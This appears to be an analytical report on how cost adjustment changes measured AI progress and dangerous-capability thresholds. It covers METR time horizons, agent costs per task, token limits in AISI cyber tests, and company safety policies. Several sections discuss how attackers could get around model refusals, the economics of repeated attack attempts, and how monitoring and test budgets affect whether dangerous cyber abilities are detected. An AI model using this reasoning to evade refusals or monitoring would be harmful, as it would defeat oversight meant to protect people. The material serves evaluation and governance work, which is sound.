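METR expects that people will eventually lose their advantage over agents at large budgets. If that happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated by many definitions. Evaluators could then describe agents' progress the way METR describes people's, by the dollar cost of each 1% improvement.

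In its review of capability metrics, METR notes that a simpler comparison remains useful when agents have overtaken people. The evaluator chooses a score and divides the human cost of reaching it by the agent's cost. If a person needs $2,500 for a 1% speed-up and an agent needs $500, the ratio is five. This method works whether or not the curves cross, provided both can reach the score, and evaluators can track the ratio from one model to the next. However, the ratio may depend on the score they choose.

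None of these measures covers people who work with agents, which is how most research teams would use them. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would be the better buy if it added less than that to the bill for tokens and experiments. The study compares only these two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

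## How cost adjustment changes estimates of AI progress

METR's graph of time horizons against release dates is some of the most widely cited evidence that AI agents are improving quickly. Newer agents may be able to do longer tasks because they achieve more for the same money, or because people are spending more money on each task. Progress that comes from higher spending runs out sooner, because at some point the agent costs more than the person it would replace.

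### The time-horizon trend

To measure a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. A better agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. Every task affects the fitted curve, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon raise it.

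According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a rate that multiplies the horizon by ten in a year rather than by 3.3. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

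The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

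The trend doesn't hold spending constant, because METR gives each model enough tokens to show its best performance. To check whether spending is driving the trend, one can track the ratio of an agent's cost for a task to a person's. At the horizon's latest growth rate, the agent's cost for a task at the horizon could rise tenfold in a year without changing this ratio, because the tasks would be ten times as long and a person's cost would rise tenfold too. Agents would become less competitive with people only if their costs grew faster than that.

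### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that costs may be growing faster than horizons. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however quickly the agent works.

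Ord couldn't rely on METR's total spending on each model, because some runs continued long after the agent had stopped improving. Ord instead used a METR chart that plotted several models' horizons against the budget per task. If h(x) is the horizon at a budget of x dollars, the hourly cost is x / h(x). On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. Human labor costs roughly follow such a line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise at first and then flatten.

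Ord marked two points on each agent's curve. The sweet spot is where the curve just touches the lowest of the constant-cost lines, so the agent's hourly cost is lowest there. Diminishing marginal returns begin somewhat earlier, although Ord describes them as beginning at this point, because the average cost can keep falling for a while after the marginal cost starts to rise. The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that 0.1 is arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

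The hourly costs he read off the chart varied widely, both between agents and along each agent's curve:

| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at best. On these figures, GPT-5 at its longest horizon cost as much per hour as the engineer, and o3 cost almost three times as much, even though each would fail half of the tasks. GPT-5's implied budget was about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

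Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending. If so, agents would be too expensive for practical use when they first reached a given horizon, and practical use would fall further behind the trend over time.

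He was cautious about the dollar figures for OpenAI's models because METR had apparently estimated them from the prices of the older o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. The comparison with human wages depends on these prices. If the true costs were a fifth of the figures above, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its longest horizon and GPT-5 $24, both well below a person's wage. The correlation doesn't depend entirely on the prices, because it also appears in a second METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, though the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest is smaller there.

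The argument's larger gap is that Ord compared agents by horizon and did not plot hourly cost against release date. He listed that plot as future work, along with adding more models and calculating the trends numerically.

### What the individual runs cost

A reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 came to the opposite conclusion using METR's records of individual runs. The author calculated each model's median cost ratio across its successful runs on tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times its 50% horizon. The median was about 3% for current frontier models, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

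The reply attributes most of the disagreement to the division in Ord's method. The budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any single task, and the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all tasks. To reach its full horizon, the agent needs a budget that covers its successes on the longest tasks. Dividing that budget by the much shorter horizon gives an hourly cost that may not apply to any task. An invented agent with a two-hour horizon shows the problem:

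| Length of task | Cost of a typical success | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1 | $1.00 |
| 2 hours | $3 | $1.50 |
| 8 hours | $40 | $5.00 |

If the horizon reaches two hours only when the budget is large enough to include the eight-hour successes, Ord's method divides $40 by two hours, giving $20 an hour. That is more than 13 times the real hourly cost of a two-hour task and four times that of an eight-hour task.

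Similarly, in METR's data, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its measured horizon didn't reach that range until the budget exceeded $10. Above $10, most of the further growth in its horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, the division gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near the horizon. The error varies so much between models that the division is also a poor guide to the trend.

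This objection is convincing about the cost of a typical success. But a median doesn't show how much the most expensive successes cost, which a buyer needs to know when deciding whether to raise a budget. Even if Ord's hourly figures are too high, his curves show that the last increases in a horizon require much larger budgets.

The 3% figure is approximate. METR's data give only the total tokens for each run, so the reply estimates cost by pricing every token at the average of the model's input and output prices. These estimates agreed reasonably well with the exact costs for the few tasks where METR had recorded them. The ratio also depends on METR's human times. If these were wrong by the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the true ratio would be between about 1.3% and 7%, and the model would still cost far less than a person.

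### Spending caps and failed runs

The reply's median leaves out failed runs, and an agent may succeed only on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Its author found that the cost ratio of successful runs fell as tasks got longer, as this selection effect would lead one to expect. Including failed runs noticeably raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and left most others about the same, again with no upward trend.

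A buyer also pays for failures, and at the 50% horizon there is on average one failure per success. If a failure costs the same as a success (3% of the human cost), the total cost per success is 6% of the human cost. If a failure costs 3.2 times as much as a success, as the token counts in *Beyond Task Success* suggest, the total is about 13%.

The best answer to the selection problem is a second analysis in the reply, which puts a cap on spending. It counts a run as a success only if the agent solves the task for less than a set fraction of the human cost:

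P(solved and affordable) = P(solved) × P(affordable, given solved)

The reply uses separate curves for the chance of solving a task and the chance that a success is affordable, because longer tasks are harder to solve but their successes are more often affordable. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product of these two chances is at least 50%.

A cost cap shortens every horizon. Suppose an agent solves half of all two-hour tasks, and a cap rules out a fifth of its successes at every task length. The agent then succeeds within the cap on only 40% of two-hour tasks. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as METR has reported, its affordable horizon would be about 1.1 hours. But if the same cap shortens every model's horizon in the same proportion, the doubling time doesn't change.

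In the reply, the 50% horizon for models since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cost cap and with caps at a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost. At 80% reliability, the range was 2.8 to 3.1 months.

The caps also limit the cost of failures. If a buyer stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost, a failed run costs at most that much. At least half the runs succeed at the affordable horizon, so the average cost per success, including failed runs, is at most 1/16 of the human cost, or 6.25%. Expensive failures therefore can't explain the trend under the caps.

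These results are still tentative. The strictest caps exclude some models, leaving fewer points for the trend. The affordability curve comes only from successful runs, which are scarce for long tasks. The data are also older than METR's November measurements, so they don't show that agents with a 27-hour horizon still cost about 3% of a person's wage.

An agent with a low cost per run may still save less than 97% of the wage bill, because a person may have to redo the tasks it fails. The reply suggests retrying failures, but retrying won't fix all of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited retries and free checking, a person would probably still have to do about a third of those tasks.

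### Larger tasks and more spending per unit of work

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt explains that the cost of running AI agents can grow for two reasons. Agents may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute for the same amount of work. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case, in which the AI's cost rises relative to the cost of a person doing the same work.

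The invented figures below compare an old agent with two possible successors, with a person's time at $120 an hour.

| Agent | Longest task at 50% success | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 hour | $4 | $120 | 3.3% |
| Successor 1 | 8 hours | $32 | $960 | 3.3% |
| Successor 2 | 2 hours | $32 | $240 | 13.3% |

Both successors spend eight times as much per task as the old agent. The first still costs the same fraction of what a person would, so improvements like this could continue indefinitely without a cost problem. The second needed eight times the money to double its horizon. If each further doubling also multiplied the cost by eight, the agent would cost 53% as much as a person after the second doubling and 213% as much after the third.

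Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then much faster as the agent nears its limits. A better model extends the proportional part of the curve. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more compute relative to human cost.

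His curves use made-up data, so they define the question without answering it. The reply's measurements support his view for METR's software tasks but don't rule out inference scaling elsewhere. Redwood Research notes that in fields where answers are easy to check, agents may keep gaining from extra compute, though at a worse rate than people do.

### How the token limit changes the trend

In AISI's cybersecurity results, the token budget affects the measured rate of progress, which might seem to contradict the reply. For models released in the year before its July 2026 report, AISI found that the trend in 80% time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For the best models, raising the limit lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

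AISI earlier estimated that the horizon at the lower limit was doubling every 4.7 months for models since late 2024. If that rate applied to the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

Each of AISI's two trends uses the same token limit for every model. Agents improved at both limits, and they improved faster at the larger one. Higher spending alone therefore can't explain either trend, although tokens are only a rough proxy for dollars.

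The reply found almost the same doubling time under every cap, while AISI found a large difference between its two limits. The main reason is probably that the reply's caps grow with the human cost of the task, whereas AISI's limits are fixed. With human labor at $120 an hour, a cap at a thirty-second of the human cost allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $52.50 for a 14-hour task. A fixed limit of $3 would be 2.5% of the human cost of the first task but less than 0.2% of the second. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit restricts the newest models most and makes the trend look flatter than a proportional cap would.

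AISI's higher limit is also cheap by the reply's standard. A person would cost $1,680 for a 14-hour task, so even a $60 run, more than any in AISI's March analysis cost, would have a cost ratio under 4%. Twenty times as many tokens can be a large increase in spending and still be a small fraction of a wage. (The comparison is rough, because the reply covers 50% horizons on METR's mostly software tasks, and the newest models in AISI's July report may have had different prices.)

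At 2.5 million tokens, the cyber agents were also not close to Ord's saturation point. With a slope of 0.1, a budget 20 times as large would lengthen a horizon by only 35%, but AISI's frontier horizon became seven times as long.

Changing the token limit partway through a trend would be a serious mistake. Suppose an evaluator tests one model at 2.5 million tokens and its successor a year later at 50 million. At a constant limit of 2.5 million, a 4.7-month doubling time would make the horizon about six times as long. The larger budget multiplies that growth by seven, making the horizon about 41 times as long. This would look like a doubling time of 2.2 months, although more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale came from the larger budget. Evaluators should therefore use the same limit, or the same fraction of human cost, for every model in a trend, and retest older models if they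 raise the limit.

### Why the gap between cheap and frontier models depends on the scale

Cost adjustment also affects how far cheap models appear to lag behind expensive ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the same data, the gap can shrink on one scale and grow on another.

One comparison is between a low-budget developer that spends a constant amount on training and a frontier developer whose spending roughly triples each year. For both, better hardware multiplies the effective compute per dollar by about 1.36 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by about 2.8. The low-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.8-fold a year, and the frontier developer's grows about 11.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the low-budget developer advances about 55% as fast as the frontier developer.

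Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's older trend, which has a doubling time of seven months, and assume that both developers were level when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. The figures below come from their formula.

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Low-budget horizon | Frontier success on 1-hour tasks | Low-budget success on 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51.3% | 29.5% |
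| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97.4% |

The gap in horizons grows from less than an hour to about 14,000 hours. The gap in success rates on one-hour tasks widens from 22 percentage points to 26, then shrinks to less than 3 because neither developer can exceed 100%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and METR's current doubling time is much shorter than seven months.

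Formally, let P(C) be the score at effective compute C. The gap between two developers whose compute grows by factors of b and a per year, with b greater than a and both greater than 1, is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀),

where C₀ is their starting compute and t the number of years. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that it rises smoothly with compute and never falls. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, apart from some irregular cases. A score that rises with log C is mighty, for example, because the gap is t × log(b/a), which grows every year.

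The two scales can measure the same underlying improvement. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and an agent makes an error on 1% of them. It completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, success on the ten-step task rises to 99%, a gain of nine points, but the horizon becomes ten times as long. Roughly, the horizon in steps is

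n = −ln(q) / ε,

where q is the required chance of success and ε is the error rate per step. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, but adds less and less to success on a short task.

The appropriate scale depends on what the user values. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each interval, so cheap models eventually become almost as useful to them as expensive ones. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and continues to benefit from frontier models. If success on a one-hour task is worth $100, the frontier model would be worth only $2.60 more per task than the cheaper one after ten years, before subtracting its extra cost. But a buyer with a 1,000-hour project might find the cheaper model of little use.

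Convergence can also take a long time. The gap in success was still growing between the second and fifth years in the table, and it would close more slowly if leading companies kept their best algorithms secret. Even a tiny lead may be worth a lot if a contract always goes to the best system.

The same reasoning applies to inference budgets. Even if one user's token budget grows faster than another's, the gap in benchmark accuracy must eventually close because accuracy has a ceiling. Time horizons have no ceiling, but Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord's analysis as evidence that returns to extra inference diminish sharply in practice. AISI's sevenfold gain suggests that, at least for cyber tasks, recent models can benefit from much larger budgets before returns diminish sharply.

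Even on the time-horizon scale, equal multiples don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result affects how to read a cost adjustment. When a spending cap cuts a horizon from 30 minutes to 10, the loss of ability may be small, but a cut from 15 hours to 5 reflects a much larger loss.

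## Capability thresholds for dangerous uses

A token limit that is too low can make AI progress look slower than it is. In a safety test, the same mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the protections it needs.

Developers and regulators use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. AI companies set these thresholds in published safety policies, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop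 a highly dangerous new threat. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning levels, and a group of its leaders considers the results alongside other evidence. Suppose the warning level is 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, and a model scores 35% with 2 million tokens per task and 60% with 50 million. Whether the model crosses the warning level then depends on how many tokens it is given.

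### Possible at any price, or affordable

A pass or fail result mixes the question of whether the model can do the dangerous task at any price with the question of whether a particular actor, such as a lone criminal or a state, can afford it.

To answer the second question, let P(x) be the best chance of success that someone can get from the model by spending x dollars in total, and let q be the chance that counts as dangerous. The lowest cost of reaching the threshold is then

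C = the smallest x for which P(x) ≥ q.

An actor who can spend B dollars in total can reach the threshold if C / B is 1 or less. If no amount of money is enough, C is infinite and the answer to the first question is no. This ratio applies, by analogy, the earlier idea of the budget needed to reach a fixed score. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses the ratio in its policy.

### Why average accuracy misleads

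A company that buys an agent for routine work cares about its average accuracy, but an attacker may need only one success. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time looks useless on a leaderboard. If each attempt costs $20, however, the expected cost of a success is $20 / 0.02, or $1,000. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.02) ≈ 149,

which costs $2,980.

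The table compares this agent, X, with an invented agent Y that is much weaker and more expensive.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $20 | $200 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one success for $1,000 | 64% | 0.5% |
| Same, for $10,000 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| Same, for $1 million | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Cost of a 95% chance | $2,980 | $599,000 |

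In a test with ten attempts, X would have an 82% chance of failing every time, and Y a 99% chance. Both would usually score zero, even though almost anyone could afford X and only a wealthy group could afford Y.

These figures assume that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the 2% is an average over 50 tasks, and that the agent always solves one of them and never solves the other 49. Retrying then doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular task, because the agent either solves it on the first attempt or never does. An attacker who can use any of the 50 can find the solvable one for at most $1,000. Evaluators therefore need to publish results for each task, and where any single success could do serious harm, the best result matters more than the average.

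The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, and failed attempts must do no harm to the attacker. If each failure carries a 5% chance of getting caught, X's chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%,

however much money the attacker has. Monitoring can therefore be a stronger barrier than price.

OpenAI relied partly on individual successes in deciding that its Astra model had reached the threshold for Critical capability in cybersecurity. After tests in early August, the company could not rule out Critical capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training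 data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

A few such successes can show that the ability exists, whatever the average score, but not how many people could afford to use it. OpenAI reports that Astra needed far fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the new test, but doesn't give the budget for the tests or the cost per success.

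### How much testing a clean result requires

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. If an agent fails all n independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 100 failures, the success rate could still be almost 3%, which is higher than X's rate.

An actor who can afford N attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 10%, the evaluator needs

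n = N × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28N

failed attempts and no successes. In other words, the evaluator has to spend about 28 times as much as the actor could. Ruling out a 10% chance for someone with $3,000 would cost about $85,000 for a single task, and for someone with $1 million it would cost $28 million. Even ruling out a 50% chance takes 4.3 times the actor's money.

Repeated failure alone therefore can't show that a model is safe from misuse by a well-funded attacker. Evaluators need other evidence, such as how far the failed attempts got, what experts can achieve with the model's help, and whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. AISI checks the last of these in its work on minimum informative budgets. It also reports how consistently a model succeeds at each budget and the hardest tasks it can solve, which helps readers distinguish a model that lacks an ability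 from one that ran out of tokens.

### The cyber range

The token budget determined the result of AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", which takes place on a cyber range (a practice network built for security exercises). No tested model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could complete it.

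Thirty million tokens is not a large expense. At the prices of AISI's shorter hacking puzzles, where runs of up to 50 million tokens always cost less than $60, one attempt at the range would cost tens of dollars at most. A human expert would need about 20 hours, which comes to $2,400 at $120 an hour. The 10-million-token limit would therefore have hidden an ability that almost any user of the model could pay for. (The comparison is approximate, because the tasks and models differ, and an attempt may fail.)

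Folkerts and colleagues found no plateau in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, so thirty million tokens isn't a natural ceiling. AISI found that the latest models scored still higher on its shorter cyber tasks with more than 100 million tokens. Failing a practice range on a small token budget is therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't attack a real company, although completing one doesn't prove that it could.

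### Attack and defence on the same budget

Cheap attacks would be less worrying if the same money helped defenders just as much. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared attack and defence in *Beyond Success Rate*. They used Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, for attack, and 31 questions from a public training competition for defence. In the training competition, players search a company's security records to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection.

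Each agent attempted every challenge and question three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per run. Afterwards, Kassianik and colleagues counted any run that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The attack columns show the share of challenges solved, and the defence columns show the share of competition points.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit | Attack, full limit | Defence, $0.80 limit | Defence, full limit |
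|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with more computation, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits this conclusion best. Doubling its spending limit for defence to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9.

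The evidence for a general rule is weak, though. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence because it already had more than 91% of the points at the lower limit. Some models may also have remembered the answers, because the competition dates from 2017. Given only the questions, with no tools or records, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 50.0%. Remembering an answer uses almost none of the budget, so memory could make defence scores look less sensitive to budget than they would be in real investigations.

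The low cost of the attacks is better established. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5 and $3.18 for Opus 4.8, but they seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one, which would make these figures about three times too high. Opus 4.8's total of $94.58, for instance, is more than one round of 39 challenges could cost at $2.10 each. Dividing the total cost by the number of successful runs in all three rounds gives about 39 cents per success for GPT-5.5, 48 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $1.06 for Opus 4.8.

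#### Refusals

A low score can also result from a model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later test, after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two tests, but the first score was clearly a poor measure of what the model could do.

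Refusals distort cost figures too. In the first test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest published cost per solved challenge, 42 cents, because a refusal uses hardly any tokens. A capability threshold requires a test of the model without refusals, since an attacker may find a way around them. The safeguards need a separate test. Refusals offer little protection for an open-weight model because anyone can download and modify it.

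### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe how thoroughly they intend to test their models, but their testing rules don't give a budget in tokens or dollars.

OpenAI aims to measure the full capability that its assumed attacker could get from the model. It uses the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound because scaffolds and prompting methods continue to improve. OpenAI does consider cost when choosing which dangers to track, since one condition is that people could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with tools from 2021.

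According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original version called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date. At the same time, it disclosed that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, but it considered it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models (Anthropic, 2026).

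The 2026 policy sets no test budget, but two of its thresholds mention money. One concerns AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $500 million a year, AI that did the same work for up to $2.5 billion a year would qualify. The other concerns new chemical and biological weapons, and depends on what a well-resourced team could do with the model. The policy's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

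Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for "appropriate" inference compute in its tests. It acknowledges that others may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than Google does when testing for it. Google therefore sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does and can use its own progress as evidence.

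Matching the adversary is the right aim, but outsiders can't check whether a developer has done so unless it states how much money it assumes the adversary has. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes updating safety policies to account for realistic high-compute use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, which may give the company a chance to make this change.

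Capability curves would help with both questions. A developer could test a model at $100, $10,000 and $100,000 per task, publish all three results and say whether the score was still rising at the highest budget. Readers could then see which results are within the budgets of different actors. Testing at $100,000 per task would be very expensive, so the developer might run only the most dangerous tasks at that level and estimate the results for the rest.

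### Rules based on training compute

Some rules avoid the problem of test budgets by using training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A regulator can apply such a rule before the model exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, depends on compute thresholds set in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight above 10²².

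Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by Toby Ord, considers what happens if developers get further gains from inference instead of larger training runs. A model trained with less compute than the legal limit could then become more capable when a user pays for longer inference runs. According to the MIRI study, Ord worries that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

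The study's data suggest that making up for less training compute would take far more inference compute. Models needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The study estimates that, in general, a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute. If either rate held across a thousandfold difference in training compute, a user would need about 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference compute. However, the study found that scores level off well before extra inference could close such a gap.

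This is more reassuring about everyday use than about rare attacks. At 3,000 times the usual cost, a ten-cent task would cost $300. Hardly anyone would pay that for routine work, but an attacker who needs only one success might. The plateaus also come from published benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, while cyber agents have kept improving at very large budgets.

Training compute still matters because larger models often make better use of extra tokens. The same study compared two models released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. The larger model improved about five times as much per additional token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one improved more on a customer-service benchmark. A limit on training compute may therefore restrict ability on hard tasks more than on easy ones, but two models are not enough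 to establish this.

Ord's second concern is that a developer could use long, expensive inference runs to produce high-quality training data, then train a better model of about the same size. A rule that ignored those runs would miss much of the compute used to create that model. The study finds that the conditions for this exist, since inference is getting cheaper and developers are choosing smaller models, but its data can't show whether companies are doing it. Training-compute limits remain useful for deciding which models to examine closely, but they can't replace tests of what a model does with a large inference budget.

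### Choosing a test budget

Setting no limit on the budget would also be a mistake, because random guessing would eventually pass many tests. An agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of success at $20 an attempt can do the task in principle, but one success would cost an expected $20 billion. Treating that agent as dangerous would make the threshold meaningless.

False alarms can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. In the comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, refusals affected 5 of Claude Fable 5's 93 runs on the defence questions. If a threshold applied to every model that could do harm, however much money that took, defenders would face these restrictions without much gain in safety.

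Missing a real danger can be far worse. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a disaster would cost $200 billion, even a one-in-100,000 increase in its probability has an expected cost of $2 million. Stakes this high justify a much larger test budget than an evaluator would use to rank coding assistants. A reasonable minimum is to test with as much money as the richest actor in the threat model could spend, or to give the best available estimate of the result at that budget.

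High costs protect against some attackers. Someone who could steal $500 from each victim would not spend $3,000 to attack each one. People with very little money may not be able to afford enough attempts to succeed, and large purchases give an AI provider more chances to notice misuse. In biology, inference may be a small part of an attacker's total cost, because the attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

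Cost is a weak barrier for well-funded actors. The programme in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars, so it could afford a 95% chance of success even with agent Y. A state may value success so highly that a difference of a few hundred thousand dollars doesn't affect its decision. An attacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, pays only the cost of running the model instead of the provider's price.

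One success can also be reused. If Y's $599,000 pays for finding a flaw that 1,000 organisations share, the cost is $599 per organisation. The price of a given ability tends to fall, so a task that only a state can afford this year may soon be affordable to a much smaller group.

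## Forecasts that assume costs keep falling

How soon a new group of users can afford an AI capability depends on how fast its price falls. Published estimates of that rate range from about 7% a year to 900-fold a year, partly because people use "price" for three different quantities.

The price per token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. The fixed-capability price is the lowest cost of reaching a given score, tracked over time. Frontier spending is the cost of running the best available system at its highest-scoring setting.

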